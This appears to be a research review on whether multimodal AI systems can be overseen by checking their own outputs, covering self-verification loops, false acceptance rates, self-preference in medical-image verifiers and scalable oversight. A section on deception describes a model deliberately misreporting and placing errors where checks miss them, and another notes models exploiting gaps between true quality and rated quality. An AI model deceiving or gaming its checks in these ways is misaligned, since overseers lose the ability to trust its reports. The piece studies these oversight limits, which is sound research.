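# Can multimodal AI systems be overseen by checking their own outputs?

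## What a self-verification loop is and what oversight requires of it

In self-verification, an AI model judges its own output. The model answers a question, then receives the question again with its answer and states whether the answer is correct. In a self-verification loop, the system uses that verdict to decide whether to keep the answer, discard it, revise it or train on it. Developers mostly build such loops to make models more accurate, but the loops also resemble supervision because they judge every output without human labour. After surveying 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) observe in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* that every improvement loop amounts to a claim that some signal can replace human judgment. A program can often test that claim for arithmetic or computer code, but it is harder to test for multimodal systems, which work with images, screens and other non-text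 input.

Two kinds of multimodal model matter most here. A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text, for example to describe a photograph or answer a question about an X-ray. A unified multimodal model both interprets and generates images. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) describes several ways to build one. In some designs, a single network predicts pieces of images just as it predicts words. In others, a vision-language model passes its internal state to a separate image generator. *What Generation Knows* (2026) reports persistent gaps between what unified models can draw and what they can recognise, so a unified model may be better or worse at inspecting its own picture than at drawing it.

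Suppose someone shows a vision-language model a photograph of a kitchen table and asks how many mugs are on it. There are five, one of them half hidden behind a kettle, and the model answers "four". Here the model is the generator, and its answer is the candidate, the output to be judged. In a second prompt, the person gives the model the photograph, the question and the candidate, and asks whether the candidate is correct. The model is now the verifier. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use this setup with medical images in *Verification Mirage*. They freeze the candidate, open a fresh context for the verifier, and use the reference answer only for scoring. Because the same model fills both roles, if it overlooked the mug behind the kettle the first time, it may well overlook it again.

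### Three uses of a verdict

The simplest use is selection, in which the model produces several answers to one question and the system keeps one that the verifier accepts. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tests a version called rejection sampling, in which a model keeps answering until the verifier accepts an answer or the model has made ten attempts. If none passes, the system keeps the last one. A mistaken verdict here results in one wrong answer but doesn't change the model.

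In revision, the generator receives the verifier's verdict and explanation, then tries again. A wrong rejection can lead it to make a good answer worse. If the verifier wrongly approves an answer such as "four mugs", nothing prompts the generator to change it, and the next round starts from "four mugs" as an approved answer. Jin and colleagues warn that a local mistake can become a persistent positive signal in this way.

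When a model is trained on its own verdicts, they affect its later answers. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reduces most self-improvement methods to one procedure, in which a model generates many answers, verifies them itself, and is trained on those that pass. Alternatively, the verdict can serve as a reward in reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) have a model answer each mathematics problem 32 times and reward every answer that matches the most common one. That majority answer is a pseudo-label, meaning that training treats it as correct although no person or outside source has confirmed it. A mistaken pseudo-label therefore affects how the model answers later questions.

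Chen, Wang and Qu point out that the same verifier score can be used to rank a model's answers and to train the model, and some systems use it for both. These uses place quite different demands on the verifier, and one that helps to pick the better of two answers may still produce scores that are poor for training.

### Why oversight has to scale, and what self-checking offers

Oversight is scalable if it stays reliable when outputs are too many or too hard for people to check unaided. The literature has two standard definitions, the older stressing the number of outputs and the newer their difficulty. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) traces the older one to Amodei and colleagues in 2016, who asked how to use limited human oversight effectively in training. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language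 Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. For example, anyone can count the mugs in one photograph but no one can do it for ten million, while a subtle finding on a scan is hard to check even once.

Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human reviewers well before its difficulty does. As evidence, they cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. They also know of no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

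Scalable oversight can keep a human as the judge. Bowman and colleagues gave people questions that they answered poorly alone and let them consult an unreliable AI assistant by chat. Participants using the assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they had without help. The study was small, with ten participants and 100 questions for each of two tasks, and it excluded one participant per task who had done too well without help. In that design, a person evaluates the model's answers and can reject them, whereas in self-verification the model also does the evaluating.

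Self-verification is appealing partly because the alternatives, which Song and colleagues review, are limited. Developers can train a separate model on human ratings, but ratings are expensive and carry little information in areas where the model already exceeds human skill. A stronger model can do the labelling, but the developer of the strongest model has no stronger one to use. The model itself is always available. *Self-Improvement in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) likewise lists reduced human effort as a main attraction of self-improvement.

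A further hope is that the check improves as the model does, since the same system generates and verifies. Oversight would then keep pace with capability without extra work, but the evidence is mixed. Song and colleagues found that, with some ways of prompting the verifier, models from larger training runs had larger relative gains from self-checking. Lu and colleagues, who also tested newer models, found that more accurate problem-solvers did not gain more from checking themselves.

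### The hope that checking is easier than producing

Self-verification relies on the idea that judging an answer takes less skill than finding one. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the standard example of a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve and moments to check. Wei also notes that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. He adds that preparation can make checking easier, since anyone with the answer key can mark a competition problem. The answer key is outside information, meaning anything in a check that does not come from the model's own judgment.

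Unlike a sudoku solution, an answer about a picture is often as hard to check as it is to produce. Substituting a solution back into an equation is a different and shorter operation than solving it, but checking that there are four mugs on a table means counting them again. Jin and colleagues argue that, for visual questions generally, a candidate answer supplies a hypothesis but not necessarily the evidence needed to test it. The verifier may have to recover the same count or spatial relation from the image that the generator needed.

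Some visual checks do change the task in a useful way. In *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked a model for a detailed description of a picture, and it mentioned a wall clock that was not there. When they asked the same model "Is there a clock in the image?", it correctly answered "No". Long descriptions tend to drift toward what usually appears in such scenes, and a narrow question interrupts the drift. Over 500 images, removing the invented objects that the model said were absent when asked directly cut the share of captions with at least one invented object from 49.0% to 36.0%.

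That result is real, but the researchers asked the question only about objects they already knew the model had invented, so the experiment could not show how often it would also have denied objects that were there. Most of the faulty captions also stayed faulty. Counting differs from the clock case because the model still has to count the mugs to answer "Are there four mugs?"

*The Future of Facts* (2026) notes that work on self-improvement generally assumes, without argument, that verification outperforms generation, and cites earlier studies in which this assumption proved fragile or even reversed. The problem is partly that the familiar examples come from problems people know are easy to check. Checking can also be harder than generating. For example, it is trivial to write a computer program that eventually stops, but impossible in general to decide whether an arbitrary program will stop.

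Song and colleagues turn the hope into a quantity that one can measure, the generation-verification gap. It is how much better a model does when it selects among its own answers by checking them than when it answers once:

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

Here f is the generator, g is the verifier, and J is the average true quality of the answers, such as the share that are correct. The verifier gives each answer a score, û_g, and w turns this score into a weight, such as 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject". f[w(û_g)] stands for the generator's answers after this weighting. In self-verification, f and g are the same model. The gap is positive when better answers tend to get higher weights, zero when the weights are unrelated to quality, and negative when worse answers tend to get higher weights.

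Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each question by the room left for improvement. A generator that is right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point, and its remaining errors are probably subtle.

### Four tests for an oversight signal

A positive gap means that checking helps on average. The people responsible for a system need more than that. They need an oversight signal: information that lets them tell the system's good outputs from its bad ones. For a model's verdict on itself to serve as one, it should

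- separate right outputs from wrong ones,
- do so on the model's own errors,
- hold up when selection or training pushes against it, and
- be open to audit from outside.

How well a verifier separates right from wrong depends on two error rates. The false acceptance rate, which some papers call the false positive rate (FPR), is the share of wrong candidates that the verifier calls correct. The false rejection rate is the share of right candidates that it calls wrong. Plain accuracy combines the two and can make a useless verifier look good. If a model answers correctly 90% of the time, a verifier that approves everything is 90% accurate but catches no errors. Balanced accuracy avoids this by averaging the share of right candidates accepted and the share of wrong candidates rejected, so the same verifier scores 50%, no better than a coin toss. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recommend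 this measure for comparing AI judges in *Balanced Accuracy* because it does not change with the proportion of right answers in the test set.

Someone who has an accepted answer in hand wants to know something else, namely how likely that answer is to be right. Bayes' rule gives it. Let p be the share of the model's answers that are right, a the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and b the false acceptance rate. Then

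P(right, given acceptance) = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

In this example, a model gets 600 of 1,000 answers right and 400 wrong, and its verifier accepts 85% of the right ones. We compare two false acceptance rates, the 71% average that Jin and colleagues measured on medical images and a hypothetical 10%. The verifier sorts the answers as follows.

| | False acceptance 71% | False acceptance 10% |
|---|---|---|
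| Right answers accepted | 510 | 510 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 284 | 40 |
| Share of accepted answers that are right | 64% | 93% |
| Share of rejected answers that are right | 44% | 20% |
| Balanced accuracy | 57% | 87.5% |

Acceptance by the permissive verifier raises confidence in an answer from 60% to about 64%, a gain that hardly justifies a second prompt. Acceptance by the strict verifier raises it to about 93%. Both accept right answers at the same rate, so the difference comes entirely from how often they accept wrong ones.

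Subtracting p from the formula gives what Lu and colleagues call verifier gain, the expected improvement from resampling until the verifier accepts. For a single question, this equals the generation-verification gap and simplifies to p(1 − p)(a − b) / (pa + (1 − p)b). The gain is positive only when a is greater than b, meaning that the verifier accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. If it accepts both equally often, the gain is zero, even if its explanations sound confident.

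Starting accuracy also matters, and it is lowest where people most want help. If the model is right only 20% of the time, acceptance by the permissive verifier raises confidence in an answer to just 23%, and acceptance by the strict one raises it to 68%. With a starting accuracy of 60%, ten acceptances in a row from the permissive verifier would raise confidence to about 90%, but only if the verifier's errors were independent, which is unlikely when one model judges the same image ten times.

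The verifier therefore has to catch the model's own errors. A verifier might catch most mistakes in a general collection but miss those that matter in a loop, where every mistake comes from the same model. Two tendencies can cause this. Agreement bias is a tendency to approve any answer, whoever produced it. Own-error dependence is an additional tendency to accept wrong answers that the verifier produced itself. Changing the prompt might fix agreement bias, but own-error dependence suggests that the generator and verifier fail on the same problems. Lu and colleagues found that, in text tasks, models that were better at solving problems more readily accepted their own wrong solutions but were slightly less permissive with solutions from other model families. A test set made of other models' mistakes would therefore make a strong self-verifier look safer than it is.

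Selection already puts pressure on a verifier, because each extra sample is another chance for a wrong answer to pass. If a model always gets a question wrong and the verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers, at least one of ten attempts will pass about 65% of the time, again assuming independent verdicts. Training puts much more pressure on the verifier because it changes the model in whatever direction raises the score, so error rates measured before training may not hold afterward. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that models trained on human approval can exploit the difference between what is good and what evaluators rate as good. A self-assigned reward has the same weakness. Shafayat and colleagues found that theirs tracked correctness early in training but later diverged from it, as the model learned to make its answers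 agree with each other at the expense of correctness.

Audit from outside means someone can test the model's verdicts against information the model did not supply, such as human labels on a sample of outputs or the actual state of a device after an agent has acted on it. Chen, Wang and Qu sort improvement loops into three groups by who validates the result. In the first, a person reviews every change. In the second, a person audits the outcomes of an automatic signal and controls deployment. In the third, no person is involved. Nearly all the work in their survey falls in the second group. Reports that self-checking succeeds thus come mostly from settings where someone had the correct answers and could check the results against them.

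*Confirmation bias* (2025) describes what it calls a dependency trap where nobody has the answers. People want AI help in areas where human judgment is unreliable or scarce, but they need human judgment in those same areas to be sure that the help is sound. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a related circularity in organisations, where oversight stops being an independent safeguard if AI systems help to write the monitors, evaluators and logs that are later used to oversee AI. Self-verification is the most direct form of this circularity because the same model produces the output and checks it.

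### Honest error and deception

So far the model has been wrong about the mugs because it failed to see one, which is an honest error. A deceptive model has the right answer and gives a different one. Bowman and colleagues want scalable oversight to cover both, including cases where models are "acting intentionally to mislead us", but a check that works on one may fail on the other.

A narrow question can correct an honest error by getting the model to report something it can see, as with the clock. It offers little protection against a model that has counted five mugs and deliberately reports four, because the same model answers the narrow question too. Conversely, a second model with no part in the deception would contradict a false statement about a mug in plain view, but it would confirm an honest miscount if both models tend to overlook half-hidden objects. Deception also changes which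 errors the verifier encounters, because a deceptive model can put its errors where it expects the check to miss them, whereas honest errors occur wherever perception or reasoning happens to be weak.

The 71% in the worked example comes from ordinary mistakes on medical questions. If that figure had been 10%, users would have had good grounds to rely on accepted answers from a model that was trying to answer correctly, but they would have learned very little about a model that was not trying to.

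## Visual mathematics: choosing among one's own answers

Much of the optimism about self-checking comes from text-only mathematics, where models can often raise their scores by judging their own answers. In 2024, Song and colleagues measured this gain in 21 base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. Each model wrote 128 answers to each of 1,320 school-level word problems from the GSM8K benchmark and judged every answer once. The generation-verification gap was the gain in accuracy from keeping only the answers the model accepted.

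When the models reasoned in writing before giving a yes-or-no verdict, the gap was positive for 20 of the 21 but small, at most 4.1 percentage points. Three of the weakest models gained almost nothing. The result depended heavily on how the researchers asked for the verdict. In another format, they ranked answers by the probability the model gave to the word "Correct" and kept only the top of the ranking. Qwen-1.5 7B gained 7.4 points this way, while the next larger model in its family lost 5.6. When the researchers asked for a score from 1 to 10, every model's most common score was 10.

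Larger models did not reliably have larger gaps. When Song and colleagues varied the generator and verifier separately, a larger verifier increased the gap and a larger generator reduced it, since a stronger model's mistakes are harder to detect. In self-verification, one model does both jobs, so these effects oppose each other. Training on the accepted answers also eliminated the gap within two or three rounds. The model's answers became less varied as it settled on wrong ones that it had accepted. This narrowing also occurred when a much larger model did the filtering, but not when the researchers filtered using the true answers.

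The results were quite different on two other tasks. The largest Qwen-2 model, which has 72 billion parameters, went from solving 9% of 4-by-4 sudoku puzzles to about 26% by selecting among its own attempts. Parameters are the numerical values a model learns in training, and their number is a rough measure of its size. Qwen-2 models with 7 billion or fewer gained nothing, even though a finished sudoku is easy to check. Song and colleagues suggest that small models lack the reasoning skill to do the check, and that they had probably seen far fewer examples of sudoku checking than of mathematical checking.

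On trivia questions, the gap was below one point for every Qwen-2 model and mostly negative for the older Qwen-1.5 models. The researchers had expected this, because a model that never learned a fact has nothing to check an answer against.

### Recognising a fact without recalling it

*The Future of Facts* challenges the trivia result. Its researchers trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as the name of a made-up cure for a made-up disease, and tested them throughout training. The models consistently learned to recognise a fact before they could produce it. When the researchers then trained them on unrelated material, recognition also lasted longer than recall. After an update replaced an old answer with a new one, the models gave the new answer but often confirmed both as correct.

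To compare recognition with recall, the paper subtracts what a verifier could score by always giving the more common verdict:

corrected verification score = accuracy − max(α, 1 − α)

Here α is the share of candidates that are wrong. If half are wrong, only accuracy above 50% counts.

The paper reports its results for commercial models without this correction, which makes a large difference to them. The researchers asked the models about past share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. GPT 5.4 nano, the smallest OpenAI model they tested, recalled essentially none of them and was 39% accurate at verification. Its uncorrected gap between verification and recall is 39 points, the largest in its family at that setting, but random guessing would have been 50% accurate at verification. The full-size GPT 5.4 recalled 45% and was 73% accurate at verification, which is 23 points above chance.

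These tests are also weaker evidence about self-verification than they appear, because the wrong candidates were not the models' own mistakes. The researchers made them by altering true values, for instance by changing a basketball score by up to ten points. A model has already found its own wrong answer plausible, and plausible errors seem to pass more easily. In a further test with music charts, the models were worse at rejecting a song that had held the same rank in a neighbouring week than a random song from the top ten.

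More reasoning did not reliably help. Raising the reasoning setting of GPT 5.4 mini from low to medium increased the share of true statements it accepted from 71% to 91%, but also increased its false acceptance rate from 46% to 57%. The same change made little difference for the larger Gemini 3 models.

*The Future of Facts* suggests that Song and colleagues found no gap because their models had seen the trivia often enough to recall it as well as they recognised it. That is hard to reconcile with the best Qwen-2 model answering only 41% of the questions correctly. The difference in candidate answers may explain more. Song and colleagues had models choose among their own answers, and a model that repeatedly produces the same false answer will probably also recognise it as familiar.

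### The geometry results

Answering a question about a diagram requires both reasoning, where self-checking sometimes helps, and reading details from an image, which may be more like recalling a fact. In *Aha Moment Revisited*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested six small open vision-language models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. All were Qwen models or built on them, and five had been trained with reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning.

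The researchers compared three ways of answering. In greedy decoding, the model answers once, choosing the most probable next piece of text at each step. In a majority vote, it answers four times and the system keeps the most common answer. In best-of-N with self-verification, it also answers four times, then sees all four answers in one prompt and picks the best. Wu and colleagues ran this selection step both with the image and with only the question and the written answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GeoQA, a collection of geometry questions with diagrams.

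| Model | One greedy answer | Majority vote | Own pick, with image | Own pick, without image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 13.8 | 16.0 | 16.3 | 15.6 |
| R1-VL-2B | 26.9 | 30.2 | 28.9 | 28.2 |
| R1-VL-7B | 39.7 | 44.2 | 44.6 | 43.9 |
| VLAA-Thinker-3B | 44.2 | 46.4 | 27.5 | 31.6 |
| VLAA-Thinker-7B | 48.3 | 52.1 | 44.3 | 46.2 |
| VL-Rethinker-7B | 60.1 | 61.9 | 59.9 | 59.8 |

The vote improved on a single answer for all six models, by 1.8 to 4.5 points. Self-verification improved on it for three models and did worse for the other three. The claim in the abstract of *Aha Moment Revisited* that both strategies enhance performance therefore overstates the benefit of self-verification. The vote beat self-verification for four of the six models, and the difference for the other two was less than half a point.

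VLAA-Thinker-3B's drop from a greedy score of 44.2 to 27.5 suggests a problem other than poor judgment. Even a judge that picked at random would score about as well as the model's average attempt, which is usually not far from its greedy score. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop in both VLAA models to a tendency to solve the problem again instead of choosing among the answers as instructed. These two rows therefore partly measure whether a model can follow the judging instructions, and are weaker evidence of whether it can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

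The contrast with text models is also less stark than the paper suggests. Wu and colleagues compare their findings with research on language models, where checking is often easier than generating, but they ran no text-only models. Song and colleagues measured gains over a model's average answer, while Wu and colleagues' main claim is that self-verification does worse than a vote, which is harder to beat. Compared with a single answer, self-verification improved three of the vision-language models by 2.0 to 4.9 points, much as it did for text models on word problems.

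### More samples and a second benchmark

Wu and colleagues also tested the five reinforcement-trained models with eight answers per question, and on MathVista, a broader benchmark that includes charts and puzzles. Voting beat self-verification with the image in all of these comparisons, and in 19 of 21 overall. On MathVista with four answers, its lead ranged from 0.4 points for VL-Rethinker-7B to 15.9 for VLAA-Thinker-3B. The MathVista results include no greedy scores, so it is unclear whether self-verification was better there than answering once.

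Generating more answers improved voting more consistently than it improved self-verification. On GeoQA, going from four answers to eight raised the voting score for all five models. The self-verification score rose for three, including VLAA-Thinker-7B, which went from 44.3 to 52.3 and overtook its greedy score. It fell for the other two, VLAA-Thinker-3B and VL-Rethinker-7B, the latter by a point.

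The paper's most surprising claim is that the judge does better when it cannot see the image. The introduction presents this as a general result, while the discussion correctly says only that it "sometimes" happens. With four answers on GeoQA, hiding the image helped only the two VLAA models, the same ones that tended to solve the problem again. Across all 21 comparisons, hiding the image raised the score in ten, lowered it in ten and made no difference in one, and the average change was close to zero. VLAA-Thinker-7B did better without the image on GeoQA but much worse without it on MathVista.

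An average effect near zero is still a bad sign for oversight. If the verdicts are about as accurate without the picture as with it, the judge is probably relying mostly on the written answers. It may detect a contradiction or an algebra mistake, but it has little means of detecting a wrong description of the picture.

Wu and colleagues also looked for self-checking within the answers. Reinforcement learning can lead a model to stop midway, announce a mistake and start again, which researchers call an "aha moment". They had GPT-4o, a separate model from OpenAI, flag answers that contained such backtracking or checking. They concluded that these answers were no more accurate, but their figures are more mixed. Among the answers selected by VL-Rethinker-7B's vote, 65.5% of the flagged ones were right, compared with 61.9% overall. However, the paper reports only each model's best result across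 methods, which favours the flagged answers, and a model may backtrack more on some kinds of question than on others. When the selected answer was wrong, another of the model's answers was both flagged and correct in 2.7% to 19.5% of cases, depending on the model.

### Why a second look may add little

Checking an answer about a diagram can require reading the diagram again. If the model assigns a 35-degree label to the wrong corner of a triangle, every later step can still be valid. A judge will then find no error in the algebra and has to match the label to the corner again to catch the mistake. An arithmetic error is easier to catch because the evidence is in the text.

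This explanation fits the results with hidden images, but Wu and colleagues did not test it directly, because they did not separate misreadings from reasoning errors. Their prompt may also have made the judge less accurate by requiring replies in the form "I choose response [number] because", which made the model name its choice before giving any reasons. Song and colleagues found that verdicts were more stable when the model reasoned first. A better prompt might therefore narrow the gap between the judge and the vote, but it would not give the judge new information about the diagram.

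Voting does not correct misreadings of an image either. It works when a model's wrong answers vary enough that the right answer is the most common. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and three different wrong ones 20% of the time each, the right answer will win most large votes. If it overlooks the half-hidden mug in 60% of its attempts, "four mugs" will usually win, and more attempts make that more likely. Voting also requires answers that a program can match, such as a number or a multiple-choice letter, so it is hard to apply to descriptions of images. Its advantage over self-verification is that it doesn't depend on the model's ability to judge its answers.

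### Larger and newer models

There is little evidence about larger vision-language models. Wu and colleagues report that GPT-5, shown a hand with six fingers, will most likely count five and will typically repeat that answer when asked to verify it. The example illustrates how one expectation about hands can shape both the answer and the check. But Wu and colleagues don't report the number of trials, and OpenAI has since released stronger models.

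Some evidence suggests that larger models may be better at checking their own answers. In the sudoku experiment, self-checking was useless at 7 billion parameters and very useful at 72 billion, so a failure in models of 7 billion or fewer does not rule out success in much larger ones. The factual tests in *The Future of Facts* also suggest that size helps, although they involve no images and do not ask models to choose among their own answers. Verification accuracy was 39% for GPT 5.4 nano, 73% for the full GPT 5.4 and 83% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even so, at the low reasoning setting, the full GPT 5.4 accepted 36% of the false statements and Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 17%.

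## Medical images: models that accept their own mistakes

Researchers created the false statements in those tests by altering true facts. Jin and colleagues instead tested vision-language models on mistakes the models had made themselves. Their audit, VeriMap, covers six open models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters. Three are general-purpose (Qwen3-VL, Gemma-4 and Phi-4-Multimodal), and three had extra training on medical material (MedGemma, Lingshu and HuatuoGPT-Vision). The questions come from five public collections of medical images, including X-rays and microscope slides. Some ask only what kind of scan the image is, and others ask for a diagnosis.

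When the models judged their own frozen answers in a fresh context, they accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones on average, and 48.5% of their verdicts were mistaken. The false acceptance rate was higher than the false rejection rate in 27 of the 30 settings (six models on five collections). Phi-4 accepted 46% of its wrong answers, while HuatuoGPT-Vision accepted 92%. But balanced accuracy was between 52.7% and 58.8% for all six models, so even the strictest model's verdicts were only slightly better than chance.

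A separate language model decided which answers matched the reference answers, and it could have made errors. This seems to be a minor problem, since only five of 1,503 answers marked wrong were marked correct when the researchers scored them again. The verifier's prompt is a more serious weakness. Like Wu and colleagues' prompt, it had the verifier give its verdict before its reasons, so a better prompt might lower the 71%.

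A small experiment with Phi-4 shows that a model's verdict can depend only weakly on the answer it is checking. The researchers took 255 cases in which Phi-4 had accepted one answer, then proposed a different answer to the same question. Phi-4 accepted both answers in 73% of them. Among 68 pairs in which one answer was "yes" and the other "no", it accepted both in 63.

### Own errors and other models' errors

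A high false acceptance rate doesn't establish own-error dependence, since agreement bias alone can produce it. Jin and colleagues overlooked this in an earlier version of their paper, where they reported that a wrong answer multiplied the odds of a verifier error by 57 and concluded that the verifier inherits the generator's blind spots. In the revised version, they treat a nearly identical figure, 56, only as evidence of leniency, and use another experiment to look for a link between the generator and verifier roles.

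In that experiment, all six models judged every wrong answer that any of them had given, without being told which model had written it. This produced 122,364 verdicts on 20,394 answers. Because all the answers were wrong, every acceptance was a false acceptance. The researchers tested whether a model accepted its own errors more often than the other models' errors.

Raw acceptance rates cannot settle that, because some verifiers are lenient with everyone and some models make more plausible mistakes. Jin and colleagues separated these influences with a mixed-effects model, a regression that also allows for repeated judgments of the same question. In simplified form, it is

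log-odds of acceptance = verifier + generator + question set + own

The verifier term measures how lenient a model is in general, and the generator term measures how readily all verifiers accept a particular model's mistakes. The question-set term accounts for differences between the five collections. The last term applies only when a model judges its own answer, and the researchers estimated it separately for each verifier. They also included terms for questions that are unusually confusing, either for every verifier or for one of them.

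The "own" term gives an odds ratio, which is the odds that a verifier accepts its own wrong answer divided by the odds that it accepts another model's, other things being equal. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so an 80% chance has odds of 4. The six ratios ranged from 2.32 to 8.53, and all were statistically significant. If a verifier accepts half of other models' errors, a ratio of 2.32 means that it accepts about 70% of its own comparable errors, and a ratio of 8.53 means about 90%.

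Models might favour their own answers, right or wrong. To test this, Jin and colleagues repeated the cross-judging on 1,200 answers, half of them right. The last two columns of the table show, for that sample, how many percentage points more often each verifier accepted its own answers than other models' answers.

| Verifier | False acceptance rate | Odds ratio for own errors | Extra acceptance of own wrong answers | Extra acceptance of own right answers |
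|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 56.5% | 3.17 | 14.0 | 13.1 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 86.9% | 5.38 | 36.0 | 10.0 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 46.4% | 2.37 | 5.8 | 12.9 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 77.4% | 8.53 | 13.0 | 14.0 |
| Lingshu-7B | 66.8% | 2.32 | 18.7 | 4.8 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 91.9% | 4.36 | 18.1 | 8.1 |

All six models favoured their own answers, whether wrong (by 17.6 points on average) or right (by 10.5 points). The difference of 7.1 points is statistically significant but uneven across models, and it falls to 3.3 points without Gemma-4. MedGemma had by far the highest odds ratio, yet it favoured its right answers about as much as its wrong ones. After correcting for multiple tests, the researchers could not establish a difference in odds for any single verifier. Much of the own-error dependence in these models may therefore be general self-preference. For oversight, the cause matters less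 than the effect, because a user who relies on the verdict receives the extra wrong answers either way.

Work on text-only judges supports the idea of a general preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), language models ranked answers to medical questions, and each model ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Telling the judges who wrote each answer slightly reduced the effect, so the models don't seem to need author labels to favour their own work. Style or shared beliefs could explain the preference.

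Question difficulty is a further complication, because a model's own wrong answers come only from questions it failed, while another model's wrong answers include questions the verifier can solve. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, found that this can make a weak judge look biased. After they compared each judge with its behaviour on another model's answers, only 51% of the examples in earlier findings remained statistically significant. The regression in VeriMap includes a term for each pairing of question and verifier, which should reduce this problem but may not remove it, because such terms work best when they are unrelated to authorship, and a verifier's own errors occur on the questions it finds hard.

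If models accept their own mistakes partly because they made them, a different verifier should help. In the earlier version of their paper, Jin and colleagues found that when other models judged the answers, false acceptance fell by roughly 12 to 20 percentage points, depending on the type of question, but overall verifier error fell by only 2 to 5 points. They also replaced Qwen and Gemma verifiers with medically trained counterparts of the same size. False acceptance on differential diagnosis fell by 21 points in one pair and 41 in the other, but false acceptance stayed above 50% for every type of question.

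### Looking again and answering again

A more direct remedy would be to make the verifier use the image properly. The earlier version of the paper reported that verifiers gave the image less weight than generators did, and suggested that they mainly judged whether the answer sounded plausible. The revised version tests this by replacing each image with the most similar one from the same collection, matched by question type where possible. If verifiers accept right answers because of visual evidence that wrong answers lack, replacing the image should affect their acceptance of right answers differently from their acceptance of wrong ones.

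Swapping the image changed false acceptances only slightly more often than true ones. After the swap, 66.4% of false acceptances and 70.4% of true acceptances persisted. In a sample of 2,273 accepted answers, the shares were higher, at 74.3% and 79.6%, but the difference was again small. Checking whether an acceptance changes with the image is therefore a poor way to separate true acceptances from false ones. The result doesn't prove that the models ignored the image, since roughly a quarter to a third of their acceptances changed and a similar scan may show the same finding.

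One reason may be that the text of a question gives away much of the answer. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six benchmarks, including two of the collections in VeriMap, and asked the questions as if the images were still there. Four much larger commercial models kept on average 70–80% of their usual accuracy. A verifier can also guess from the text, and then it may accept both a right answer and a plausible wrong one even after the image is changed. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Zafar, Murali and Vashist ran a related test of medical question answering with real, blank and shuffled images, on four of the five collections in VeriMap.

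Showing the model where to look did not help much either. For 194 answers, Jin and colleagues used existing annotations to mark the relevant region of the image. Acceptance fell by 7.6 points for wrong answers and 6.4 points for right ones, so the verifier became stricter but not clearly better at telling them apart. Cropping the image to that region lowered acceptance more for right answers (23.8 points) than for wrong ones (13.7 points). The sample was too small to rule out a moderate benefit or harm.

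The other obvious remedy is to hide the proposed answer, since seeing it might incline a model to agree. Jin and colleagues had each model solve the question again without seeing its first answer. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer repeated the original error or was compatible with it. In a stricter count of 1,503 wrong answers, re-solving produced the right answer only 125 times, or 8.3%. Even on questions with two possible answers, where a random guess would be right half the time, re-solving corrected only 13.9% of errors.

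Anchoring on the proposed answer is therefore at most a small part of the problem. The model usually repeats its mistake because it reaches the same conclusion from the image and question.

### Five rounds of correction

Each round of revision gives a verifier another chance to either catch an error or approve it. Jin and colleagues tested this by having each model alternate between answering and verifying for five rounds, on 696 questions from two of the collections.

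Between 66.9% and 96.0% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end and were accepted. The loop also made some correct answers wrong, and final accuracy fell for five of the six models. Qwen3-VL had the largest decline, at 17.2 percentage points, while HuatuoGPT-Vision changed by 0.3.

The wording of the revision prompt may have caused part of that damage. The prompt included the verdict ("a verifier assessed your answer as" correct or incorrect) and then asked for "a corrected answer", even when the verifier had approved the original. Keeping approved answers without requesting a revision would avoid this confusion.

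Language models can also make the opposite error of rejecting their own correct answers. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models became worse at recognising right answers over successive rounds of checking. They kept sending those answers back for revision, and eventually broke more answers than they fixed. Measuring only how many errors a verifier catches would miss this problem.

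### Turning a disagreement into a visual test

A further experiment suggested that a verifier needs help that is relevant to the question. Jin and colleagues took 40 scans with a marked region and asked whether the region's centre was left or right of the middle of the scan, or above or below it. Without help, five models gave a correct verdict on a proposed answer in 48% of attempts. This rose to 57% when the researchers supplied the coordinate that settled the question, but was 44% when they supplied the other coordinate, which was accurate but irrelevant.

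Only relevant evidence helped, and even then accuracy was 57%, which is low for a question that the supplied number answers outright. Excluding attempts that produced no usable verdict raised accuracy only to 60%. These small models evidently have trouble using visual evidence as well as finding it.

MirageCheck, which Jin and colleagues built on these findings, is designed to obtain the relevant evidence before the proposed answer can influence it. It follows an earlier attempt to test individual answers against the image without additional training. *V-Loop* (2026) points out that common methods measure how uncertain a model is about a question, which is only an indirect sign of whether a particular answer is true.

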